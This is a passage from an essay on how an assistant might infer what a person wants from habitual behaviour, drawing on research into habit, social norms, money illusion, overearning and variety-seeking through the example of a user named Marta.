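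People also seemed to know about their habits without acting on that knowledge. They predicted fairly accurately that the payments would have a lasting effect. They heard about the payments three weeks before they started, so someone who planned ahead, as Becker and Murphy assume smokers do, would have begun cutting down early to make the paid weeks easier. The volunteers did this very little, if at all. Their response was 12 percent of what the researchers' model predicted for people who took full account of habit formation.

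Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31 percent of the time people spend on these apps, or 48 minutes a day. That is more than twice the 22 minutes people saved with limits, because each lapse strengthens the habit that leads to the next one. The 48-minute figure depends on a model and its assumptions, including how quickly habits fade. The researchers also guided people through setting the limits, and they expect that only offering limits would have had a smaller effect.

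An agent shouldn't apply the average to everyone. According to the brief, self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22 percent of the volunteers but more than 100 minutes for 13 percent. About 42 percent said they didn't want to change how much they used their phones. The volunteers weren't representative of American adults, and the experiment took place in 2020, before short videos became as popular as they are now.

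Overuse also does not mean that people would be better off without the apps, since they may want to use them less and still want to use them a good deal. The brief puts the loss from self-control problems at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year for all American users. It also reports estimates that individual platforms are worth from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year to their American users. The payments for reducing use raised an index of self-reported well-being by only 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because people concentrated better, and there was no significant change in happiness, anxiety or depression. In another experiment the brief describes, people who stayed off Facebook or Instagram for an extra five weeks gained about 0.05 standard deviations on a related index.

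### Telling the explanations apart for Marta's coffee

| Explanation | Observable sign | What it implies for Marta's coffee |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic response | She takes the usual bag even when she says the coffee has got worse, but stops when the shop moves it | Her purchases reveal little about what she wants now, so the assistant should ask |
| Untried alternatives | After a shortage makes her try another brand, she doesn't go back | Offer her samples before treating her loyalty as a preference |
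| Acquired taste | She has tried others recently and still prefers hers, even without the label | Keep buying it |
| Lapse of self-control | She asks in advance for a limit, then drinks more than she planned | Keep buying the brand, but in the amount she asked for |

More than one of these can be true at once. Marta may reach for the bag automatically, love the taste, and wish she drank two cups a day instead of four. In that case, repeating her orders would get the brand right but the quantity wrong. The assistant may avoid most of the guesswork by asking her, although she might say the coffee "tastes good" without having compared it with any other in years. In a pilot survey for the popcorn study, 17 of 22 people gave roughly that reason for eating popcorn at the cinema. The later experiments suggest that people who often eat it there may keep eating even when it doesn't taste good.

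Even a purely automatic habit can be worth having because it saves effort, as Harsanyi noted of his coffee drinker. Larcom and colleagues cite research suggesting that people repeat about 45 percent of their behaviour every day. If they had to weigh all of it afresh, they would have little attention left for anything else. Marta may want a decent coffee that she doesn't have to think about, and her usual bag provides it.

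The effort Marta saves by not having to choose is a reason to leave her in peace, but not a reason to favour her usual brand. Once the assistant does the shopping, any decent coffee it chose for her would save her the same effort. She would lose that benefit if it asked her about every bag, but answering once, when the price goes up or the beans change, would take very little effort.

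## Whether custom carries knowledge or only pressure

Marta may find it hard to explain to her assistant why her village gives such expensive wedding presents. Perhaps earlier generations learned something useful that nobody now remembers, and dropping the custom would be a mistake. Or perhaps each family gives only because the others do, and all of them would be glad to stop.

### Customs that work without an explanation

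Hayek, who thought that people learn nearly all their wants from one another, also defended the rules they inherit. In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960) and later books, he argued that rules of conduct spread when the groups that follow them do better than other groups, even if nobody understands why the rules work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* similarly compares a system of norms to a grammar, which nobody designed. If Hayek is right, a custom can draw on more experience than any one person could gather or put into words, so being unable to justify it is a weak reason for giving it up.

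The anthropologist Joseph Henrich gives the example of bitter cassava in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). Many people in the tropics eat this root, which contains substances that release cyanide. Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash the roots to separate the fibre and starch from the liquid. They boil the liquid, and leave the rest for two days before baking it. A cook who only boiled the roots would get rid of the bitter taste, and her family would probably feel fine that evening. But small doses of cyanide can cause illness over years, and she would have little chance of connecting the illness with the steps she had skipped. The Portuguese took cassava to West Africa in the seventeenth century without the Amazonian method of preparing it. Henrich reports that chronic cyanide poisoning is still a health problem in Africa.

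Stigler and Becker's explanation of custom, that it saves people the effort of searching, doesn't quite cover this case, because the cook could experiment sensibly for months and only become more confident in the wrong answer. An assistant that noticed how much she disliked grating and offered her a quicker recipe would slowly poison her family.

Other customs last because people punish anyone who breaks them. Punishment can preserve a useless custom as easily as a good one, so a custom's age is poor evidence that it works. An assistant could instead ask what would happen to someone who broke the custom in secret. The cook would still get ill, but if Marta gave a small present and the neighbours never found out, she would keep both her money and their goodwill. This test can miss benefits that depend on many people taking part. If the presents help keep a group of families mending one another's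 roofs, one secret cheat would do little damage, but the families might stop helping one another if everybody cheated.

### Food customs far from home

A custom that works well in one place may work badly in another. Atkin (2016), in *The Caloric Costs of Culture*, studied Indian families who had moved between states. In earlier work he had argued that regional tastes in India formed around locally abundant foods. A taste for rice is cheap to satisfy where rice grows well, but a family that moves may take the taste to a place where rice is expensive.

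Atkin used two national surveys, from 1983 and 1987–88, which covered 240,040 households and 169 foods. Interviewers visited about ten households in each village or city block, so he could compare migrants with neighbours who faced the same prices. In about 6 percent of households, the husband or wife had come from another state. For the same spending on food, these households got 1.6 percent fewer calories per person than similar neighbours.

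The loss was 7.2 percent among families where both spouses had migrated and their home state's usual foods gave fewer calories for the money than the local ones. With their neighbours' tastes, these families' median intake would have risen from 2,156 to 2,317 calories per person a day, and the share below India's official calorie norms would have fallen from 57 to 46 percent. Even among those at least 500 calories short of the norms, the loss was 5.3 percent. But the quarter of migrants whose tastes best suited local prices got 2.1 percent more calories than their neighbours.

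Atkin gives several reasons to doubt that the migrants simply didn't know the local foods or how to cook them. Where home foods were a poor bargain, migrants who had arrived at least 20 years earlier still lost about 1.7 percent of their calories. Women also did most of the buying and cooking, so ignorance should have mattered more when only the wife had migrated. But the loss in such places was 3.3 percent when only the husband had migrated and 1.9 percent when only the wife had.

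This is good evidence that many migrants wanted their old food for its own sake. Their new neighbours ate differently, so any pressure from them would have discouraged the old diet, although relatives and fellow migrants may have encouraged it. It is less clear whose tastes the household was following. Atkin attributes the gap between husbands and wives to men's greater power in household decisions, so some wives may have eaten less to satisfy their husbands' tastes.

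The lost calories don't measure what the familiar food was worth to the migrants. Suppose two sisters love rice equally. One moves to a village where rice is expensive and gives up 5 percent of her calories to keep eating it. The other moves to a village where it is cheap and gives up nothing. If the first sister understands what she is giving up, the rice is worth at least 5 percent of her calories to her, and she might have given up 10 percent if she had needed to. If she doesn't realise how eating less will affect her health in later life, some of the loss may be a harm she would want to avoid.

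Atkin recognises both possibilities and finds some support for the view that migrants understood the trade-off. Where their home foods were poor value, migrants bought foods closer to the local diet, though their diet still differed from it.

An official who wants to feed hungry people has good reason to respect tastes formed by habit, whatever he thinks of them. During the Bengal famine of 1943, the authorities sent large amounts of wheat and millet to people who were used to rice. An official inquiry later described stores of wheat going bad because so few people wanted it. Atkin suggests giving people vouchers to buy the foods they prefer.

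### Preferring to do what others do

A migrant who cooks rice among wheat-eaters evidently wants it whether or not the neighbours do. Other preferences depend on what the neighbours do and think. Bicchieri (2006), in *The Rules We Live By*, a chapter of *The Grammar of Society*, uses such preferences, which she calls conditional, to explain social norms. A person with a conditional preference wants to follow a rule provided she believes that enough other people follow it and that enough of them think she ought to. Bicchieri and Sontuoso, in *Game theoretic accounts of norms*, call the first belief an empirical belief and the second a normative expectation.

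Bicchieri uses the word "custom" more narrowly. According to a review of her later book, *Norms in the Wild*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she keeps it for similar behaviour that people would each choose regardless of what others do, such as eating a tasty local food. She would call the wedding presents a social norm if people give them only because of what others do and expect.

A custom of this kind can last even if everyone dislikes it. Suppose Marta and her neighbour Elena are each choosing a present for the same wedding, and both would rather spend less. If both give small presents, each has 4 points of satisfaction. A large present costs the giver 2 points. Giving less than the other woman costs 4, because people will talk. In the table, Marta's points come first:

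| | Elena gives a small present | Elena gives a large present |
|---|---|---|
| Marta gives a small present | 4, 4 | 0, 2 |
| Marta gives a large present | 2, 0 | 2, 2 |

If Marta expects Elena to give a large present, she gets 2 points by doing the same and nothing by giving a small one. Elena is in the same position. Once both expect large presents, neither can gain by changing alone, although each would be 2 points better off if they changed together. At the wedding, each sees the other's large present, which confirms her expectation.

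Marta doesn't have to be certain about Elena for this to happen. A large present earns Marta 2 points whatever Elena does. If *p* is the chance that Elena gives a small one, a small present earns Marta 4*p* points on average, so it is the better choice only if *p* is more than one half. If Marta thinks the chance is 40 percent when it is 70 percent, she will give a large present because of a mistake about her neighbour.

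The assistant couldn't discover any of this from the presents alone. If Marta loved being generous and got 3 extra points from giving a large present, she would have 5 points whatever Elena did, and would give one even if everybody else stopped. Bicchieri suggests asking people to imagine that others had stopped. Someone who nearly always tells the truth may never have thought about whether he would lie in a world of liars, and might realise when asked that he would.

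People may also show their dislike of a norm by avoiding situations where it applies. Bicchieri cites Colin Turnbull's study of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who mended leaking roofs at night so that nobody could offer help and expect a favour in return. If Marta is often away on the day of a wedding, she may have a similar reason.

### When people misjudge what others think

If people follow a custom because of what they believe about others, correcting those beliefs should change what they do. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, tested this in Saudi Arabia, where husbands commonly have the final word on whether their wives take a job. They recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh and gathered them in groups of about 30 from the same area.

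In an anonymous survey, 87 percent of the men agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. On average, they guessed that only 63 percent of their group would agree. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance, in which most people privately hold a view but wrongly believe that most others reject it.

The researchers then told a randomly chosen half of the men how many in their group had agreed. Each man next chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matches women with jobs. Three to five months later, the researchers phoned the men and collected answers from 381 whom they could match to the original survey:

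| Result | Men who weren't told | Men who were told |
|---|---|---|
| Signed his wife up for the job service | 23.5% | 32.0% |
| Wife had since applied for a job outside the home | 5.8% | 16.2% |
| Wife had since interviewed for one | 1.1% | 5.8% |
| Wife was now working outside the home | 7.4% | 9.4% |

The sign-ups are the most reliable result, because each man had to give up a gift card to sign his wife up. Husbands reported all the later results, and a man who had learned that others approved of working wives may have been more willing to mention his wife's applications. The interview figures come to about 2 wives in one group and 11 in the other, and the small rise in employment could easily be due to chance.

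Sign-ups rose from 21 to 34 percent among men who had guessed the true figure or lower, but not among those who had guessed too high. This is the expected pattern if the correction mattered, but the difference between the two groups wasn't statistically significant.

The researchers also worked with a Saudi survey company that was hiring about 300 women to conduct interviews for a day. The women could work by phone from home, or face to face in shopping malls for 20 percent more pay. Among those who heard nothing about men's opinions, 18 percent chose the malls. The share was 15 percentage points higher among those who first heard that 82 percent of young married men supported women working outside the home. Because the women made the choice themselves, this is more direct evidence of what they wanted. Some were apparently willing to work outside the home but held back because they expected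 disapproval.

The men might have claimed to support working women only because they thought the researchers wanted to hear it. To check this, Bursztyn and colleagues gave some men in a national survey a list of statements and asked only how many they agreed with. Other men got the same list without the statement on women's work. By comparing the two groups' average counts, the researchers estimated support for that statement without learning any individual's opinion. The estimate was 80 percent, close to the 82 percent who agreed when asked directly.

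A man can sincerely think that women should be allowed to work and still not want his own wife to. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a survey of students at a university in Riyadh, largely confirmed that people underestimate support for women's work, but questions about the effect on the family produced markedly different patterns. In the main experiment, 68 percent of the men who heard the true figure still took the gift card. They had learned what other men approved of but not what other men did, and in the national survey only 4 percent of wives worked outside the home. If a man's preference depended on both, the correction removed only one of his reasons for holding back. Some wives may also have had no interest in a job, and the researchers didn't ask them.

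The researchers also did not ask the men their own opinions again after telling them the figure. Some may have changed their minds about women's work, rather than about what the neighbours would think.

A later survey of 703 married men suggests why the misunderstanding lasts. Men who very rarely discussed the subject with male friends and relatives underestimated support by an average of 40 percentage points, compared with 4 points for men who discussed it very often. Silence may cause the mistake, or men may keep quiet because they expect disapproval.

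### Acting for someone who wants to do as others do

Suppose Marta's assistant has records of ten weddings at which she gave a month's wages. If it concludes that she wants to give a month's wages, it will keep giving that much even after the other families have cut their presents to a week's wages. She would then waste about three weeks' wages at every wedding, and might embarrass her neighbours into giving more again. If her preference depends on what the others give, the assistant should give about what they do.

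For this, the assistant needs to know what other families now give, how they would react if Marta gave less, and whose reactions matter to her, and her own records don't contain that information. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Bicchieri observes that in some traditional households, whether a mother breastfeeds from birth may depend mainly on what her mother-in-law would think. Marta may care about only the few families who would help with her roof. She can tell the assistant who they are, but she may be wrong about what they think. The men in Riyadh knew, on average, about half of the others in the room and still underestimated their support.

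Breaking the custom can still hurt Marta even when she has better information. In the table, she gets nothing if she alone gives a small present, however much Elena dislikes the custom. Elena might even take a small present as an insult, because everyone else is still giving large ones. So if the assistant discovers that most families want smaller presents, it should tell Marta but not send a small one yet. Marta could then talk to Elena, but the assistant shouldn't do so for her without permission, because she could lose her neighbours' goodwill if word got around that she resented the presents.

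An anonymous count, like the one in Riyadh, would let each family learn what the others think without exposing anyone. They could then agree on a limit, which would also change what each expects the others to do. The same problem arises with child marriage, according to the review. Telling parents that their daughter would benefit from staying at school is often not enough, because they may fear that she will find it harder to marry when she is older.

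Marta's assistant can't arrange such an agreement by itself, though an official or a respected neighbour might. Until someone does, every family's assistant could faithfully copy what the other families do, and the families would all keep sending presents that nobody wants to give. But somebody should find out what the couples do with the money before proposing a limit. If it pays for their first home, the village would need another way to help them.

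Marta's preference may also be only partly conditional. The review gives the example of handwashing, which people may do partly for their own health and partly because others expect it. Marta might happily give one week's wages whatever the neighbours did, and the other three weeks' only because of them. If she moved to a town where wedding guests bring a bottle of wine, the assistant could drop those three weeks' wages and ask whether she still wanted to give the one week's.

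## Whether people pursue money and novelty beyond what they gain

Nobody in Marta's village can see her savings account, so custom doesn't easily explain why she keeps adding to it. It doesn't explain why she buys a new phone every year either, if her neighbours keep theirs until they break. Both wants could be reasonable, since money protects her against bad luck and a new phone may be better than the old one. But people may also keep pursuing money or novelty when more of it no longer benefits them.

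### When money becomes part of happiness

Mill argues in *Utilitarianism* (1863) that money is originally no more desirable than a heap of glittering pebbles, because its whole worth lies in what it can buy. Yet many people want it for its own sake, which Mill has to explain because he holds that happiness is the only thing desirable as an end. He answers that people come to associate money with what it gets them, until having it pleases them directly. Money then becomes a part of their happiness, as music or health can be, and not only a means to it.

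Mill approves of this process because he thinks life would offer few pleasures if people could enjoy only what satisfies their most basic desires. His one limit is that an acquired desire must not do more harm than good to the general happiness. The love of money, power or fame can make a person dangerous to others, whereas the love of virtue benefits them. Marta's saving seems well within this limit.

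The philosopher G. E. Moore objected in *Hedonism*, a chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903), that Mill had contradicted himself. If people desire money in itself, then pleasure is not the only thing they desire, and coins can hardly be part of a pleasant feeling. The objection works against Mill's claim that people desire nothing except happiness, but it is weaker against the more modest claim that having money can give someone a real pleasure she didn't have before.

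Whether this makes Marta's later desire legitimate depends on whether having money makes her happy or she only thinks it would. Mill includes both cases when he writes that the lover of money "is made, or thinks he would be made, happy" by possessing it. If Marta feels calm and pleased when she looks at her balance, she gets something from her savings even if she never spends them, but if she only expects to feel that way once the balance is a little higher, she may never get it.

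Mill also describes a person who no longer desires a thing but keeps pursuing it out of habit. Marta may have started saving to escape poverty, and may now save every month because she always has. Mill says that what results from habit "affords no presumption of being intrinsically good". His argument therefore supports her saving if it gives her pleasure or spares her worry, but doesn't show that saving does either.

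### Money as a tool and as a drug

In *Money as tool, money as drug*, the psychologists Lea and Webley (2006) ask why people want money so strongly when it has no biological use. On the tool theory, people want money as they want a hammer, because it helps them get other things. On the drug theory, money acts on people somewhat as nicotine does. It triggers a response that evolved for another purpose, without providing the benefit the response evolved to secure. Lea and Webley suggest that this response comes from human instincts for trading and for playing with objects. They think the tool theory explains much of the desire for money, but that the drug theory is needed to explain the rest.

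Critics doubted that the "drug" metaphor was useful. *Evolutionary psychology and functionally empty metaphors* (2006), a comment on the article, points out that the distinction between tool and drug is hard to apply even to sex, food and drugs. Lea and Webley replied in *Money: Motivation, metaphors, and mores* that money is best seen as both.

Even if the drug theory is true, Marta might not be better off with less money. A drug-like want doesn't improve biological fitness, but fitness is different from welfare. Music may do nothing for a listener's chances of having children, and coffee is a drug, yet both can improve a life. The tool theory doesn't show that she saves the right amount either, since a person can have more of a useful thing than she will ever use.

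The two theories differ about what should matter to her. If money is only a tool, she should care about what it will buy, not the number printed on it.

### Does the number matter?

In *Money Illusion* (1997), Eldar Shafir, Peter Diamond and Amos Tversky asked people about two imaginary workers, Ann and Barbara, who both start on $30,000 a year. In her second year Ann gets a 2 percent raise, and there is no inflation. Barbara gets a 5 percent raise, but prices have risen by 4 percent, so her pay buys only about 1 percent more. When asked who was doing better in economic terms, 71 percent correctly chose Ann, but 64 percent of another group thought Barbara was happier.

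A harder question concerned three people who each buy a house for $200,000 and sell it a year later:

| Seller | Change in all prices | Sale price | What the sale price is worth in the first year's money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | Down 25% | $154,000 | About $205,300 |
| Ben | None | $198,000 | $198,000 |
| Carl | Up 25% | $246,000 | $196,800 |

Adam did best and Carl did worst. Yet when Shafir and colleagues asked people to rank the three deals, nearly half put Carl's first, and more than half put Adam's last.

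The result seems solid. FORRT's *Money Illusion*, a record of attempts to repeat the study, lists a successful 2021 replication that found an effect of almost the same size for the question about Ann and Barbara. In *Are individuals in China prone to money illusion?*, Mees and Franses found that Chinese respondents were often somewhat more likely than Americans to base decisions on real values, but that the two groups answered similarly when asked about happiness.

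People who chose Barbara may not have been confused, since they were guessing how another person would feel, and most people asked about the economics got it right. Barbara may be happier if she enjoys hearing that she got 5 percent. A similar reaction appeared in a 1986 survey by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler. In that survey, 62 percent of respondents called a 7 percent pay cut without inflation unfair, but only 22 percent objected to a 5 percent raise with 12 percent inflation, even though workers lose about the same buying power in both cases. Someone who judges welfare by experience would have to count Barbara's pleasure in her raise, for as long as it lasts.

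The illusion does more harm when it affects a decision. Suppose Marta has €60,000 in an account that pays 1 percent interest while prices rise by 4 percent. After a year she has €60,600, but it buys only what about €58,300 would have bought a year earlier. If she is saving to pay for a roof or a long illness, she is wrong to see the larger balance as progress. Her assistant can tell her so without questioning her wish to be secure.

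A software assistant would probably do this sum correctly. In *Money Illusion in Large Language Models*, Ciganovic, Macchitella and Panaccione (2025) asked six language models the same kinds of question, and the models mostly answered in real terms. That isn't strong evidence of how they would advise a customer, because the original questions are famous and the models may have learned the answers in training. An assistant that reasons only in real terms could also misjudge how pleased Marta will be with a 5 percent raise.

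### Working for points and chocolate

Points, like money, have no value of their own. *Medium Maximization* (Hsee et al., 2003) calls this kind of token a medium, which people receive for their effort and can trade for what they want. In one experiment, students chose between six minutes of work for a gallon of vanilla ice cream and seven minutes for a gallon of pistachio. About three quarters chose the vanilla.

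Hsee and colleagues offered another group almost the same choice, but the tasks earned points that students exchanged for ice cream. The six-minute task earned 60 points and the seven-minute task earned 100. Students with 50 to 99 points could have vanilla, while pistachio required 100. More than half chose the longer task and got pistachio. The points had no other use, so these students apparently did more work for an ice cream that most people like less because the work earned more points.

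The students may have had a better reason. In a shop, a higher price often means higher quality, so some may have taken the extra points as a hint that the pistachio was special. Even so, the points were a poor guide, because they carried no real information about the ice cream.

A medium such as money can also hide how quickly benefits shrink. Suppose Marta can work up to four hours of overtime a week at €20 an hour, and each hour reduces her enjoyment by 4 points. The first €20 pays for a dinner with friends that is worth 10 points to her. The second €20 is worth 6, the third 3 and the fourth 1. After two hours she is 8 points ahead. If she works all four, she is only 4 points ahead, although each hour added the same amount to her pay.

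*Overearning* (2013), by Hsee and three colleagues, tested for this kind of excess. People spent five minutes listening to pleasant music, and could interrupt it with an unpleasant noise to earn chocolates. They then had five minutes to eat what they had earned and couldn't take any away. Some earned a chocolate for every 20 noises and others for every 120. Those on the better rate earned nearly 11 chocolates on average and ate a little over four. Those on the worse rate put up with roughly as much noise and earned between two and three.

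People seem to have worked until they were tired of working. If they had been working towards the number of chocolates they wanted to eat, those on the better rate should have stopped much sooner. In further experiments, people were happier when the researchers limited their earnings or prompted them to think about what they would do with the chocolates.

A little excess would have been sensible, because it is better to leave one chocolate behind than to run out, but nearly seven left over is a lot for such a short meal. A more serious problem with comparing the chocolates to money is that they became worthless after five minutes, while Marta's savings will still be there when she is eighty. The experiment shows that people can earn more than they can use, but Marta can't learn from it how much she will be able to use.

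Other research made a bolder claim, that merely reminding people of money changes how they behave. *The Psychological Consequences of Money* (Vohs, Mead and Goode, 2006) reported nine experiments in which such reminders made people more self-sufficient but less helpful. But in 2014 the Many Labs project repeated a related experiment, on whether pictures of money make people more favourable to the existing social system, with more than 6,000 people and found essentially no effect. A 2019 meta-analysis by Lodder and colleagues, covering 246 experiments, did find a moderate average effect, but also clear signs that studies with positive results were more likely to be published. There is therefore little reason to think that Marta will become selfish if the assistant shows her a bank balance.

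### What more money does for people

Considerable evidence suggests that people are right to want more money. In 2010 Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that Americans' day-to-day happiness stopped rising with income at about $75,000 a year. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth, who had used people's phones to ask them at random moments how they felt, found no such limit. To find out why their results differed, Killingsworth and Kahneman worked with the psychologist Barbara Mellers to reanalyse the phone data, which came from 33,391 employed American adults, in *Income and Emotional Well-being* (2023).

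Kahneman and Deaton's limit appeared only among the least happy fifth or so, whose happiness rose with income up to about $100,000 and then levelled off. Perhaps extra money can't relieve some kinds of misery, such as grief or depression, once a person has enough for ordinary needs. Among people in the middle of the range, happiness kept rising, and each doubling of income went with about the same increase, whether from $50,000 to $100,000 or from $100,000 to $200,000. Among the happiest people, the increase became steeper above $100,000.

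Happiness differed only slightly with income. Earning four times as much was associated with about the same increase in happiness as a weekend, and the increase was less than a third the size of the drop associated with a headache. In a 2024 report, Killingsworth found that very wealthy people were considerably more satisfied with their lives than people who earned over $500,000 a year.

Richer people may be happier partly because cheerful or healthy people earn more. Lotteries help isolate the effect of money, since luck decides who wins among people who bought similar tickets. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020), in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, studied Swedish players 5 to 22 years after a draw. Winners of large prizes were still more satisfied with their lives, although the prizes had less effect on happiness and mental health. This is hard to reconcile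 with the idea that people simply get used to having money. But unlike Marta if she works overtime, the winners didn't give up their evenings for the money.

Savings can also help without being spent. Suppose there is one chance in ten each year that Marta's roof will need €8,000 of repairs. In most years she won't touch the money she keeps for it, but it protects her every year. *How Your Bank Balance Buys Happiness*, by Peter Ruberton, Joe Gladstone and Sonja Lyubomirsky (2016), compared the accounts of 585 British bank customers with their survey answers. Those with more cash available were more satisfied with their lives, whatever their income, investments and debts. The study can't prove that the cash made them more satisfied, but its results fit the idea that a reserve brings peace of mind.

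The same study suggests that the first few thousand euros matter most. Marta's first €8,000 pays for the roof, and the next €9,000 would cover six months without work at €1,500 a month. Once she has €60,000, another €1,000 protects her against unlikely or far-off events. Old age is the main exception, because she doesn't know how long she will live or how much care she will need.

### Choosing too much variety in advance

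Marta's taste for new phones raises a similar question about novelty, which Scitovsky thought comfortable people get too little of. Several experiments suggest that people sometimes plan more novelty than they want. In *The Effect of Purchase Quantity and Timing on Variety-Seeking Behavior* (1990), Itamar Simonson had students choose a snack for each of three class meetings. Of those who chose all three snacks in advance, 64 percent picked three different ones, compared with 9 percent of those who chose each snack on the day.

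In *Diversification Bias*, Read and Loewenstein (1995) repeated this with 378 students, six snacks and at least a week between classes. They also tested several explanations. If students choose variety because they aren't sure what they like, tasting the snacks first should reduce it. If they choose it to learn about the snacks, promising them a taste of everything straight afterwards should also reduce it. And if students who choose week by week vary their snacks less only because they forget to, a reminder should increase variety.

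| How the students chose | Share who chose three different snacks |
|---|---|
| One each week | 8% |
| One each week, with a reminder of earlier choices | 16% |
| All three in advance | 45% |
| All three in advance, after tasting every snack | 46% |
| All three in advance, knowing they would taste every snack afterwards | 34% |

None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on how much variety students chose. Some students who had chosen in advance later said they would prefer a different snack from the one they had ordered. Of the 37 who changed their minds at least once, 31 wanted less variety than they had planned. They couldn't swap, so they had little to gain by admitting a mistake.

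One explanation is that people imagine eating the three snacks closer together than they will. A second chocolate bar is less appealing straight after the first, but a week later the first makes no difference. Students who ordered two of one snack and one of another usually put the single one in the middle, as if they expected to be tired of their favourite by the second week and to want it again by the third.

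People also seem to think that things they choose together should be varied. On Halloween in 1993, Read and Loewenstein offered children two kinds of chocolate bar at two neighbouring houses. All 13 children who took two bars at one house took one of each kind. Of the 25 who took one bar at each house, only 12 got one of each, although the houses were less than a minute apart.

These are small studies of cheap snacks, and choosing a second-best snack does little harm. Wong and Feldman (2025), in *Choice Bracketing revisited*, give some support to the wider idea that grouping choices changes them. With 896 American participants, they successfully repeated six of seven experiments, including one on how many puddings people would order for a week. They left out the snack experiments because these took place in the field.

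This problem is especially relevant to someone who buys for others. Read and Loewenstein describe a party whose host had bought several kinds of good beer. The guests quickly finished one kind, which was also the host's favourite, and left much of the rest. An assistant that orders a month's coffee at once could make the same mistake by buying Marta four different bags because a varied order looks more thoughtful.

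### Songs, museums and the pleasure of repetition

People sometimes switch too soon even when they choose one thing at a time. Ratner, Kahn and Kahneman (1999), in *Choosing Less-Preferred Experiences for the Sake of Variety*, found that people listening to songs often switched to ones they liked less, and enjoyed them less than they would have enjoyed repeating a favourite.

When Ratner and colleagues played a short sample of a favourite song 15 times in quick succession, listeners enjoyed it clearly less after about the sixth time. But a favourite can still be the better choice after it loses some appeal. Suppose Marta's favourite song gives her 8 points of enjoyment the first time and 7 each time she repeats it straight away, while a song she likes less gives her 5. Four plays of the favourite add up to 29 points. Alternating the two songs gives her only 26, even if the favourite is back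 to 8 each time.

Brown and Feinberg (2004), in *How Variety Alters Experience*, reanalysed some of the original data and found that variety had two opposite effects. People with more songs to choose from picked worse ones, but enjoyed any given song more than they would have with fewer to choose from. The first effect was larger, so overall they enjoyed what they heard less.

Ratner and colleagues found that people looking back rated the varied sequences higher, even though they had enjoyed them less at the time. The volunteers who chose to repeat the longer spell in cold water were also following their memories. If Marta spends each holiday in a different town, she may enjoy the weeks a little less than she would have enjoyed returning to her favourite town, but be gladder afterwards that she went. Someone who counts only enjoyment at the time must call this a loss. Others might reply that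 memories of a holiday can give pleasure for decades, and that this pleasure should count too.

Some people seem to seek new experiences mainly for the memories. Keinan and Kivetz (2010) propose that consumers collect unusual experiences to build an "experiential CV" because they feel they should use their time productively. If they are right, new experiences work rather like the points in Hsee's experiments, since a person can keep adding to her list without asking how much she enjoys each item.

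People may also underrate familiar experiences. In seven studies by O'Brien (2019), with 3,356 participants, people did something once, such as visiting a museum exhibit, watching a film or playing a video game. Some then predicted how much they would enjoy repeating it, while others repeated it. Those who repeated it enjoyed it more than the others predicted, even when they enjoyed it less than the first time. The gap was larger for complex things, apparently because people noticed details they had missed. In later studies, some people accepted a disadvantage to avoid a repeat that would have been at least as enjoyable as the new alternative.

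This suggests that Marta may not have seen everything her old phone or her favourite town has to offer. It applies less to her coffee, because after fifteen years she has probably discovered all it has to offer, and she likes it for being familiar.

### When trying something new pays

A person who always repeats her favourite may never learn that something else is better. Suppose Marta's usual coffee gives her 7 points a week. An unfamiliar coffee has a one in four chance of giving her 10, and otherwise gives her 4. It gives her 5.5 on average, so for a single week she should stay with her usual coffee.

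But she can try the new coffee for a week, then keep it if it is good and go back if it isn't. She loses 1.5 points on average in the trial week, but has one chance in four of gaining 3 points in every later week, which is worth 0.75 points a week on average. She can expect to make up the loss after two more weeks and to be about 37 points ahead after the 51 weeks left in the year, even though she will probably dislike the coffee. An observer who looked only at the trial week would most likely see her choose something worse, and might wrongly call it a mistake.

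Some London commuters found better routes during the strike, which suggests that people often explore too little. This is consistent with the snack experiments. Students already knew what peanuts and chocolate bars taste like, so they had little to learn, and promising to let them taste everything made no clear difference. A commuter who has never tried the neighbouring station may have much more to learn.

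Exploring is most worthwhile when a trial takes little money or effort, the options really differ, and there is plenty of time left to use what one learns. It is worthwhile only if the result can change a later choice. If Marta would go back to her old coffee however good the new one was, she won't use anything she learns from trying it. Once she has tried every coffee in the shop, she has no reason to keep exploring until the beans change.

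But if Marta wants variety for its own sake, like the diner who alternates between meat and fish, she needn't stop trying others once she has found the best coffee.

### What would show that Marta is mistaken

Marta's saving could be a mistake in several ways. She may think her balance is growing when its buying power is falling. The assistant can show her both figures and see whether she moves the money or stops worrying about the difference. She may also have kept to a target from years ago, as the people with the chocolates kept working. The assistant could ask her what the next €5,000 is for. If she answers "my old age", it can help her estimate how much that might cost. If she can't think of anything, and she is missing dinners with friends to earn it, she is probably giving up more than she gains.

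Having no purpose for the money isn't enough to show that Marta is making a mistake, though. She may feel calmer with €60,000 than she did with €50,000, in which case she is getting the pleasure that Mill described. But if she had been sure that €60,000 would make her calmer, and it didn't, that would be a reason to doubt her prediction when she is just as sure about €70,000.

The assistant should also be more careful about telling her to spend than about telling her to save. If she saves too much at fifty, she can still spend the money at sixty, but she may be unable to earn back what she overspends. She can't postpone everything, though, since friends move away and some trips become too physically demanding with age.

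Each spring she could write down how much she expects to like the new phone in six months, then compare that with how much she likes it when the time comes. Hsee and Zhang (2004) suggest one reason her prediction might be wrong. People who compare two options side by side notice differences that matter little once they have only one of them. In the shop she can see that the new screen is sharper than the old one, but at home she looks at only one screen. If her predictions were too high two years running, and she bought the phones because of them, the purchases were mistakes by her own standards.

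Perhaps she predicts correctly that the excitement will last a week. In that case, she can judge better than anyone else whether a week's excitement is worth €600 to her. She might also say that she buys each phone to find out whether the new ones are better. But if she has already decided to buy next year's phone whatever she thinks of this one, she isn't using what she learns.

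## How an agent can infer wants from habitual behaviour

Marta's assistant can ask her what her savings are for, but relatives who must decide whether doctors should keep an unconscious patient alive have to use what they know of his life to work out what he would want. Software that learns people's wants from their behaviour has a similar task, usually with more records but less personal knowledge of them.

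### When nobody can ask the person

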